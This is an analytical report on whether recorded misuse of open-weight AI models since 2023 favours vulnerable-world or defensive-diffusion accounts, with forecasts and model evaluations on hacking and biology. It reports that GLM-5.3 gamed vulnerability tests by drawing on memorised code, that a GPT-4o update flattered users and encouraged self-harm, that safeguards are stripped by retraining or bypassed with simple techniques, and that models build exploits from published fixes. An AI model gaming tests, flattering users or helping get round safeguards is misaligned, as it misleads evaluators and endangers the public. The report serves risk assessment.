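# Recorded misuse of AI since near-frontier open-weight models appeared, as a test of vulnerable-world stories

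## What do the vulnerable-world and defensive-diffusion stories claim?

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the trained numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter such a model, and nobody can recall it. Since 2023, several developers have published near-frontier models, meaning ones that match what the best unpublished models could do up to about a year earlier.

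People who study the risks of AI disagree about the effects of wide access to it. In the vulnerable-world story, wide access to a powerful technology lets a few people cause a catastrophe unless someone tightly controls access or behaviour. In the defensive-diffusion story, wide access strengthens defenders at least as much as attackers, so harm stays manageable. By December 2026, there were more than three years of AI-assisted hacking, fraud, propaganda, sexual imagery and violence to compare with the two stories. The comparison only works if it is clear what supporters of each story are committed to.

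### Bostrom's hypothesis

The vulnerable-world story takes its name from philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back after drawing it.

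Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are very hard to produce, and only nine states have the weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that a battery, some glass and a piece of metal were enough to make one. He argues that secrecy would have failed because other physicists would have made the same discovery, and that a ban on nuclear research would have led clever people to guess the reason. Governments could have confiscated glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed. Nobody would have needed to organise this destruction, because in any large population some people would blow up a city out of hatred, for ransom, under a delusion or just to see what happens. Bostrom calls those who would do such things even if they would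 suffer greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual", and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million.

The hypothesis generalises from this case. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

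- **Weak policing.** States cannot watch people closely enough to stop virtually every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly condemns.
- **Weak global governance.** No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate where their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Varied motives.** Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

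Leaving the condition would take far stronger policing or global governance, or both, and Bostrom has in mind real-time surveillance of everyone. He does not argue that such measures are worth adopting, but they are so drastic that it matters a great deal whether the hypothesis is true.

He counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or cuts world economic output by more than half for longer than a decade. That share of the population is more than double the share killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. A mass-casualty attack here means a deliberate attack that kills 100 or more people in one event, and 100 deaths is about one ten-millionth of his threshold. Such an attack would be a warning that a vulnerability might exist, but it would be far from confirming one.

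Bostrom describes several kinds of vulnerability, including some that arise between states. The kind relevant to open-weight models is "Type-1", where destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups. Whether a model creates this vulnerability by making an attack easier depends on how much damage one success does and how many people would try. Bostrom thinks most cities might well survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, but that civilisation would probably last only a few years if the same team could, with a year's work, release a disease that kills billions.

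How dangerous a technology is also depends on its surroundings. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Nielsen at first thought that physics and a civilisation's level of technology determine whether "recipes for ruin" (cheap, simple and immensely destructive procedures) exist, but he came to think this too simple. Whether a given microbe can start a pandemic depends partly on what immune systems have already met, and fire is much less of a threat to a city that has firefighters, building laws and fire-retardant materials. Nielsen also proposed a rough converse, the Friendly World Hypothesis: it is extremely unlikely that humanity will ever attain capabilities that make its end near-inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic condition. He deliberately avoided making this the strict logical opposite of Bostrom's claim, and he treats the two as ends of a range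 with many positions in between. The defensive-diffusion story is towards the friendly end, though it covers only AI and not every future invention.

### Open-weight, closed and hosted

Applying the hypothesis to AI requires knowing who controls a model once people are using it. A closed model is available only through its developer's own service, where the developer can monitor use and withdraw access. With an open-weight model, the user can hold a copy. Hosted access means using any model, open-weight or closed, on someone else's servers, where the host may keep records. A fraudster who uses an open-weight model through a hosting company may therefore leave records with that company, while running the same model on a private machine leaves none with any provider.

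The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, uses "hosted access" more narrowly, for models that people can reach only through a particular application. It also distinguishes open-weight from open-source models, since most developers who publish weights don't release their training code or data.

Publishing a model's weights limits what its developer can do about misuse. Developers of closed models commonly filter requests and answers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a person who has the weights can leave the filters off. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model until it stops refusing. Casper and colleagues think enough retraining defeats any safeguard, so protective methods can at best make the retraining laborious.

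They illustrate the loss of control with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. If OpenAI had found a comparable fault in its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, with more than three million downloads a month, it could have published a corrected model but could not have retrieved the copies people had already downloaded.

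### From a published model to a catastrophe

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, sets out the pessimistic argument before rejecting the policy that people usually draw from it. With the publication of weights written in, the chain runs as follows:

1. A model becomes able to give a person of ordinary skill much of what a specialist in biology or hacking can do.
2. Someone publishes the weights of that model, or of another that has caught up with it.
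3. Users remove the safeguards, and no one is in a position to notice or to withdraw the model.
4. Among the many people who can now use it, a few want to cause destruction on a very large scale.
5. One of them succeeds, and existing defences do not contain the damage.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the same person has rarely had both the ability and the motive to kill many people. Someone capable of releasing a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, whereas the disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers lacks the skill and the discipline. He argues that a model able to guide the loner through the work over weeks or months would break that pattern, and that the motive "only has to materialize once".

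Amodei also raises what he considers the best objection, that people who could carry out such an attack may not try. A biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and could demand more patience than most of them have. Amodei calls this flimsy protection, because motives change and because organised terrorists, such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001, have shown plenty of patience. He may be right, but he has the least evidence for this link in his argument, because developers can measure what a model knows but nobody has a comparable measure of how many people would act on it.

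Amodei writes mostly about people renting powerful AI, and his first protection is the guardrails that companies run around their own models. Publishing a model's weights matters to his argument because it removes those guardrails. How much it matters depends on marginal risk, the harm that open-weight models add beyond what closed models and older tools already allow. If criminals can trick closed models into helping them, publication adds less harm. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and still add up to a large increase.

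### The rival chain

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They doubt that safeguards inside a model do much to stop determined attackers. Whether a task is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or from someone trying to steal a password. They conclude that effective protection comes from downstream defenses such as mail filters, secure browsers and checks on who buys dangerous materials. If they are right, stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model removes a fairly weak barrier, and the stronger ones remain because they are outside the model.

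In the defensive-diffusion story, far more people have an interest in keeping computers, banks and hospitals working than in wrecking them, and all of these defenders can download a capable open-weight model. They can use it to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers find them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Google's use of language models to find bugs in open-source software. Restricting the models would take this help away from defenders, while well-resourced attackers could train their own.

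Finally, some bottlenecks lie outside the model. A would-be bioterrorist who has a model's advice still has to obtain materials and equipment, so controls on those work wherever the advice came from. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has been enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Copies of a model have no such physical bottleneck, so trying to control them is unpromising, which is a reason to guard the materials needed for a weapon.

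Defenders have to act for any of this to happen. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given spread of a given capability. Toner likewise wants governments to use the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's appearance in a few leading models and its arrival everywhere. A careful defensive-diffusion story is therefore conditional on defenders using their head start.

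The two sides are closest on hacking and furthest apart on biology. A software company can send out a repair quickly, though not every customer will install it. A disease spreads on its own, while detection, vaccination and treatment require organising huge numbers of people quickly. Amodei therefore gives defenders better odds against hackers than against biological attack. He also thinks the bottleneck offered little protection at the start of 2026. The United States did not require companies that make genetic material to screen their orders, and he cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. This evidence suggests that hardly anyone was guarding the bottleneck, though it may still be real.

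### What could count against either story

Bostrom's hypothesis is very hard to test. It covers every technology humanity might ever develop, as Nielsen observes, and even a catastrophe would not prove that catastrophe had been near-inevitable. The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence against the hypothesis. Nielsen imagines a planet where the air smothers ordinary fires but the sands are made of magnesium. Its inhabitants would think it absurd that a fire could consume the whole surface, until they learned enough chemistry to start one.

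An observation can favour one story over the other without proving either. How strongly it does so depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the vulnerable-world story is true divided by its probability if the defensive-diffusion story is true. An observation that is about equally probable under both stories, such as criminals trying out a new tool, should hardly change anyone's mind, however alarming it is. A lasting rise in successful break-ins, with repairs falling further and further behind, would favour the vulnerable-world story, because pessimists fear it and optimists say it is unlikely. Likewise, the absence of an attack counts against a story only to the extent that the story implied an attack was likely by now, and only if someone would have noticed one.

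A claim about what should have happened "by now" needs a date, and Bostrom gives none. He considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also allows that a discovery could create a vulnerability that lasts only until protection becomes affordable. So even if defenders do well against every attempted misuse of 2026's AI models, the hypothesis could still be true because of an invention decades away.

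Evidence from before the end of 2026 can refute a story only if the story names a technology, a kind of harm and a date. It can't refute Bostrom's "at some point", or the optimists' promise that AI will help defenders in the long run. Amodei's version falls in between. He names the technology and the harm, but he expects the risk to build up over "a few years" and thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as one becomes widely possible. A year without such an attack therefore fits his account about as well as it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's.

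## What did each side predict that can be checked?

A checkable forecast needs an event, a deadline, a capability condition (what models must be able to do before the forecast applies), and an observation that would count against it. If someone predicts that publishing a model as good as a trained virologist will lead to attacks, a year without attacks is not evidence either way if no such model was available. Most well-known statements about open-weight models lack at least one of these four parts, usually the deadline.

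### One forecast worked through

The pessimists' most precise prediction is in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (Amodei, 2023), given to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI models could supply the steps in a biological attack that require specialist knowledge not found in textbooks or on Google. The models of 2023 supplied some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that in two to three years models would "fill in all the missing pieces" if nobody put "appropriate guardrails and mitigations" in place.

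Amodei forecast a capability that he said could greatly widen the range of people technically able to mount a large attack. He did not predict that any of them would mount one, so the absence of a biological attack by mid-2026 doesn't count against him. On the more generous reading, his deadline was 25 July 2026.

The forecast applies only if guardrails are not in place, so a closed model that refuses such requests doesn't test it. Anthropic had already trained its own model to refuse them and had built systems to catch people who made them. An open-weight model is a fairer test because users can remove its guardrails. Amodei himself warned that bad actors might repurpose open-source models once those became powerful enough. The forecast fails if specialists remove the safeguards from the best open-weight models of July 2026 and still find gaps that an untrained person could not get past.

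That leaves the word "substantial", which could stand for almost any probability. Suppose a supporter of the defensive-diffusion story would have put the chance at 5 per cent. If Amodei meant 20 per cent, then the probability of the capability failing to appear was 0.80 on his view and 0.95 on his rival's, a likelihood ratio of about 0.84. A miss would be almost no evidence against him. If he meant 70 per cent, the ratio would be 0.30 to 0.95, or about 0.32, and a miss would favour the rival by roughly three to one. (The percentages are only illustrations, as Amodei gave none.)

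The forecast also varied between accounts. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes a spoken version without the condition about guardrails. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reports Amodei's fear that AI could create bioweapons "in as little as two years". Someone who knew only the newspaper version might have expected a weapon by July 2025 and judged Amodei wrong when none appeared.

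### Two papers on publishing weights

Amodei was speaking about AI models in general. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) tested open-weight models in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* They asked 17 people in the Boston area to play bioterrorists who were open about their aims, and to question two versions of Llama 2, then the largest model with published weights. One was Meta's original, which had cost millions of dollars to train. Outside developers had retrained the other to stop refusing requests, for about $200.

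Meta's version almost always refused openly malicious requests, and the altered one nearly always tried to help. Participants had one to three hours, and none produced a plan that the researchers judged completely feasible, though one came very close. No group worked with a search engine alone, so the exercise can't show how much the model helped. Gopal and colleagues answer that a patient tutor makes a hard project look feasible, and that this affects what people attempt. They say they never claimed the information was secret.

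They predict that releasing more capable models "will trigger the proliferation of capabilities sufficient to acquire pandemic agents". They concede that the models of 2023 "arguably have not yet crossed the threshold" where the harm outweighs the benefit, but say flatly that future models will. They give no date and, more importantly, don't define the threshold. Developers have released many stronger open-weight models since Llama 2 (see the timeline in Lambert, 2026, in *Open Language Models*). If none of those releases gives an untrained person access to a pandemic agent, a defender of the forecast can reply that the models weren't yet capable enough. An independent measure would avoid this circularity, such as a trial of whether novices with a named open-weight model do better than novices with a search engine.

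In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) make the more careful claim that for some models "likely to be developed in the near future" the risks of publication may outweigh the benefits. They argue that developers should not publish those models, "at least not initially". They too thought that then-current models arguably fell short of the most dangerous level. The paper has more than twenty authors and includes a note that not all of them endorse every claim.

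The most testable claim from Seger and colleagues is that they expected publishing AI models to help attackers more than defenders as the models improved, whereas publishing the code of ordinary software helps defenders more. They expected this partly because flaws in a model are slow and costly to fix and partly because nobody can make every user adopt the corrected version. The claim would look doubtful if defenders with strong open-weight models kept fixing vulnerabilities faster than attackers exploited them. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) reports Seger's view that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. This is compatible with the 2023 paper, which listed wider control over AI among the benefits.

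### "Disaster", "severe" and "fine"

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and let only a few partners use it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and favours open models, collected some of that week's reactions in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said on 10 April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. Anthropic had written on 7 April, when it launched Project Glasswing around Mythos, that such capabilities would spread before long and that the fallout "could be severe". On 9 April the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Mythos would give attackers a "cornucopia of zero-day exploits" (ways to use flaws that nobody has yet repaired) and that the result would be "chaos". Lambert chose these lines to defend his own claim,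 so they are not a fair sample of what people worried about AI were saying. He thought Mowshowitz's was the more reasonable.

Lambert's own forecast began that same month with Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He guessed that running a model the size of Mythos would take about a hundred high-end chips and cost something like $10,000 a day, which meant far fewer people could use it than could download it. He expected the best attackers to get better tools, but he didn't think publication would amount to "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet". He recalled earlier alarms over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 that had passed. He said he might be wrong because he didn't know how much special expertise had gone into Mythos or how bad the world's software was. He allowed that hacking might be a red line for publishing weights, and he thought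 image generators had crossed an earlier one by enabling sexual deepfakes.

These forecasts all depend on attackers having a model as good as Mythos. That condition became roughly true in August 2026, when the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos. Lambert himself treats GLM-5.3 as the model that crosses the threshold.

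On 6 October, when GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month, Lambert wrote that if Mythos had leaked as open weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected a clear increase in incidents and thought a leak would be bad for society, but that it would look "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". He also said that his opponents had in effect made a falsifiable prediction that current open-weight models would cripple computer infrastructure and cause substantial harm of a kind not seen before AI. By the end of the month, he had conceded that he should have said what he meant by "fine".

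If criminals broke into twice as many companies in the year after GLM-5.3's release as in the year before, and did $20 billion of damage while power, water and hospitals kept running, Lambert could say that he had correctly predicted an acceleration. Anthropic could say that $20 billion is severe, and that in any case it only wrote "could be". Wiblin's supporters could point to the bankrupt companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* would fit that year best, since it predicts that criminals with open-weight models will cause "some number of billions of dollars in damage" and treats that as bearable.

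A fair test needs a threshold that separates the two sides' predictions. Lambert's later essay suggests one by contrasting technology companies having to work extra hard with a world where "public infrastructure is actually going down". Repeated, lasting failures of public services caused by attackers using near-frontier open-weight models would count against Lambert, while a year without such failures would count against Wiblin.

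It would count only moderately, though, because Wiblin was talking about a leak in April, and by August software makers had had four months to make repairs. If those repairs prevented a disaster, then Wiblin was right and Lambert wrong about an April leak, even though nothing terrible happened after August. Records from 2026 can't fully settle what an April leak would have led to, because there wasn't one.

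Other warnings can't be proved wrong as worded. In *AI #192*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote on 29 October that there had been no major damage yet because friendly testers had found most of the important holes. He added that the world was living on "borrowed time" and that "eventually this will stop being true". He may be right, but "eventually" sets no date by which the prediction can be judged.

### What the optimists promised

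Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter in July 2024 alongside new versions of the company's open-weight Llama models. In the extract in LWN's *Zuckerberg: Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he promises that open source will keep power out of a few companies' hands and let people deploy AI "more evenly and safely across society". Testing this directly would mean comparing our world with one where all the best models are closed, which nobody can observe. A weaker test would compare the harm people do with open-weight and closed models, relative to how much people use each. Even that test would probably make open models look safer than they are, since private use leaves no record.

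Zuckerberg never promised to publish everything. A year later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* that Zuckerberg cited the risks of superintelligence as a reason for caution about future releases. He did not say that the earlier ones had done harm.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offered a programme more than a prediction. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", short for defensive (or decentralised, or differential) acceleration, which means speeding up the technologies that help defenders. The essay's main qualification is that AI is "fundamentally different from other tech" and deserves unique care. His follow-up, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), lists the progress so far, including open-source vaccines, prediction markets and a "growing recognition of the value of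 healthy indoor air". Recognition is an easy standard to meet, and Buterin sets no target for how many buildings should have clean air, which is what would hinder someone trying to spread a disease.

Narayanan and Kapoor wanted their forecasts to be testable, so that people could tell whether AI was behaving like normal technology. They describe what they see as "the median outcome" and give no probabilities. A forecaster who names a median expects things to turn out worse about half the time, so refuting their forecast would take a run of attacks that ordinary defences failed to contain, rather than a single mass-casualty attack.

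In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they also predict that governments will either invest heavily in resilience or be forced into harsher and less effective measures, such as trying to stop AI from spreading. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan adds that such efforts make shocks "much more sudden" when they come. Mythos is a partial example, since a few partners had the capability for months before anyone could download something similar. But a sudden jump in hacking after August wouldn't show who was right, because Narayanan could blame the restriction and the pessimists could blame the release.

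The industry made its case on 24 July 2026 in an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had just come close to the best American models, and officials in Washington were considering restrictions. The letter had 25 signatories at launch, including Microsoft and Meta. By 2 August it had 235 (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can recall a released model. On safety, they say only that openness "may be one of the most important paths". They are firmer on defence, saying that open models allow many teams to find and repair vulnerabilities. This can be checked by counting both discoveries and repairs. If the number of known but unrepaired vulnerabilities keeps growing, the claim about repair has failed.

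Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* calls the company the most prominent holdout, and critics accused it of protecting its closed-model business. Many signatories, most obviously Nvidia, also have money at stake. Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement Anthropic published. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", said Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagreed that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers", and thought the opposite "at least as likely". He again used the example of biology, where he thought defence would take years at best.

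The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested. Their positions, as written, are compatible, because the signatories never wrote "necessarily" and Amodei never said that attackers would certainly win. Amodei wants to settle the matter with tests before release, but those tests can only measure what a model is able to do, not how defenders and attackers will use it.

One further forecast concerns 2028, so it cannot be checked yet. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, on what might happen if a minor lab published a very powerful model that year. He thinks the authorities would probably catch a terrorist group that used it to build a bioweapon, because governments would by then have superintelligent AI and unprecedented powers of surveillance, but he adds,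 "I'm not confident." His optimism fits Bostrom's hypothesis rather well, since it relies on the kind of surveillance that Bostrom thought a vulnerable world would need.

### The forecasts as tests

The table has "none" where a forecaster set no deadline. For the forecasts about hacking, this report adds a deadline of August 2027, a year after the release of GLM-5.3, to give criminals time to adopt the model and investigators time to report what they find. Most entries in the last column are also this report's interpretations, and the forecasters might dispute them.

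| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Condition | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | "Substantial risk" that models supply every specialist step of a biological attack | July 2026 (passed) | No effective guardrails | The best open-weight models of July 2026 leave gaps that untrained people can't close |
| Gopal and colleagues, October 2023 | Published weights spread the ability to obtain pandemic agents | None | Models well beyond Llama 2; threshold undefined | Novices with a much stronger open-weight model do no better than with a search engine |
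| Seger and colleagues, 2023 | Balance "likely to skew" towards attackers | "Near future" | Highly capable models | Defenders keep closing holes faster than attackers use them |
| Wiblin and Mowshowitz, April 2026 | "Disaster"; "chaos" | None (August 2027 added) | Attackers have a Mythos-level model; roughly true since August 2026 | No lasting failures of public services |
| Anthropic on Glasswing, April 2026 | Capabilities spread; fallout "could be severe" | "Not be long" for the spread; none for the fallout (August 2027 added) | Same | Losses stay on their earlier trend |
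| Amodei, July 2026 | Worry that biology favours attackers | None | Models that can help make pandemic-level viruses | Defences against a new virus reach people in weeks, not years |
| Zuckerberg, July 2024 | Open source makes AI safer to deploy | None | None stated | More harm per user from open-weight than from closed models |
| Buterin, January 2025 | Defensive technologies advance | None | None stated | The listed technologies stay little used while attacks improve |
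| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Median outcome: AI behaves like normal technology | None | Investment in resilience | Repeated attacks that ordinary defences fail to contain |
| Industry letter, July 2026 | Many teams find and repair flaws | None | Defenders have models comparable to attackers' | The backlog of unrepaired flaws keeps growing |
| Lambert, October 2026 | "Acceleration", no "step change" | None (August 2027 added) | Mythos-level open weights; roughly true since August 2026 | Lasting failures of public services, or losses far above the earlier trend |
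| Kokotajlo, quoted February 2026 | Authorities "probably" stop a bioweapon group using open weights | 2028 | Governments have superintelligent AI | Such a group succeeds |

Only the first of these forecasts has passed its deadline. Checking it requires knowing what the open-weight models of July 2026 could do in biology, whether or not anyone tried to use them. The hacking forecasts began to apply in August 2026, so by December they had applied for about four months, which is long enough for an early indication but too short for a firm conclusion. The other biological forecasts depend on a loosely defined level of capability, so informed people could disagree about whether the models of late 2026 have reached it.

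## How long have dangerous capabilities been available to download?

Evidence about either story starts to accumulate when people can first download a model capable of the harm in question, and that date varies widely between harms. By December 2026, people had been able to download models that write fluent propaganda for more than three years, but models good at building advanced exploits for only a little over three months. Little recorded misuse in 2024 would therefore be some evidence about propaganda but none about advanced hacking.

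### The releases

| Weights published | Model | Developer | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | Up to 70 billion parameters (trained numbers) |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Nearly six times as large |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | Reasons in writing before it answers |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI | Two models, the larger being gpt-oss-120b |
| 16 June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Probably the most capable open-weight model at the time |
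| Late July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Launched on 16 July |
| Late August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Launched on 14 August |
| By December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Successor to Kimi K3 |

For the two models that launched before their weights were published, exposure time starts when the weights came out. Moonshot promised the weights of Kimi K3 by 27 July, and TechInformed confirms that it published them. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that only selected security partners could use the model during that time.

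GLM-5.2 is probably the right model for judging Amodei's forecast about biology, because Kimi K3's weights were due at almost exactly the forecast's deadline.

All of these models trailed the best closed ones, though estimates of the lag vary with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, both for general ability. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason for the difference is that public questions end up in training data, which would inflate the scores of any developer trying to catch up. The post also found that the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1.

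### Hacking

Hacking is the best-measured of the dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public comparison of open-weight and closed models, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It had two parts:

- **Narrow tasks.** Each model got five attempts at each of 70 tasks. Of these, 18 suited a technical person with little security experience and 8 needed an expert with ten or more years of it.
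- **A simulated company network.** Starting with a foothold inside, each model tried to complete a 32-step attack across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. It averaged each model's progress over ten runs.

GLM-5.2 did about as well on the narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A full run on the network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model.

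The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-defended real one, since nobody was defending it and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking. One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and scores how powerful an attack it can build from each. GLM-5.2 earned 21 per cent of the available points and Claude Mythos earned 57 per cent. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that two security companies found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models, but they tested how well it investigated incidents and discovered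 flaws. Turning a flaw into a powerful attack is a separate skill, and in June the open-weight models were still far behind at it.

Kimi K3 closed only part of this gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model reached step 17 of 32 on average on the same simulated network. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two agencies took this to mean that it could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself once someone gave it initial access. But on ExploitBench it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, whereas the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

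GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model to come close to the best closed models at building exploits. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that it produced working exploits nearly as often as Mythos. Anthropic sells competing closed models, but independent tests also showed a large improvement. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, each with several stages that depended on one another. The model completed three of them at least once (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*), which was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 had solved nothing in the company's earlier test of multi-stage attacks (Irregular, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*).

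Irregular also found a reason to discount some scores. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, the model had drawn on a memorised version of the original code, which makes the task easier than finding an unknown flaw in unfamiliar software. Closed models did this too, so the finding casts more doubt on absolute scores than on the comparison between open and closed models.

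*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes some security fixes before they reach users. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from these fixes and built working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. Working from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, and Mozilla could shorten the delay before fixes reach users. Still, the result weakens one of Lambert's reasons for calm, the high cost of running a model like Mythos. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as GLM-5.2, and an ordinary criminal could afford $1,000.

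### Had attackers got a Mythos-level model?

Whether GLM-5.3 met the condition behind the April forecasts of "disaster" and "chaos" depends on the test. In September CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). GLM-5.3 launched in August, so a four-month lag leads back to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, gives a longer lag, which leads back to January or February, before Mythos appeared.

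The two estimates probably differ because they weigh different skills. Anthropic compared the models at building exploits, where GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos, while Epoch AI used an aggregate index. Irregular's results suggest that GLM-5.3 was weaker at completing long attacks, since OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test. From late August 2026, then, attackers could probably download a model close to Mythos at writing exploits, but not clearly one close to it at running a whole operation. If the next few months pass without a disaster, supporters of the April warnings can fairly say that their condition was only partly met.

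### Safeguards

Model developers also test how often a model refuses harmful requests, but refusals do little to delay when people can start using an open-weight model's dangerous capabilities, because users can remove its safeguards. CAISI therefore treats the results of its refusal tests on GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven even when left in place. The model refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals, because those tasks stated no malicious purpose. GLM-5.3's safeguards were weaker still. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past them in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded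 models. These results matter mainly for hosted access, where a host could keep the safeguards running.

### Biology

The evidence on biology is much thinner, and most of it doesn't measure what the forecasts predict. The 2023 exercise by Gopal and colleagues covered only Llama 2, a far weaker model than those of 2026.

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored willingness and detail but not accuracy, so a long, confident and wrong answer would have counted as dangerous.

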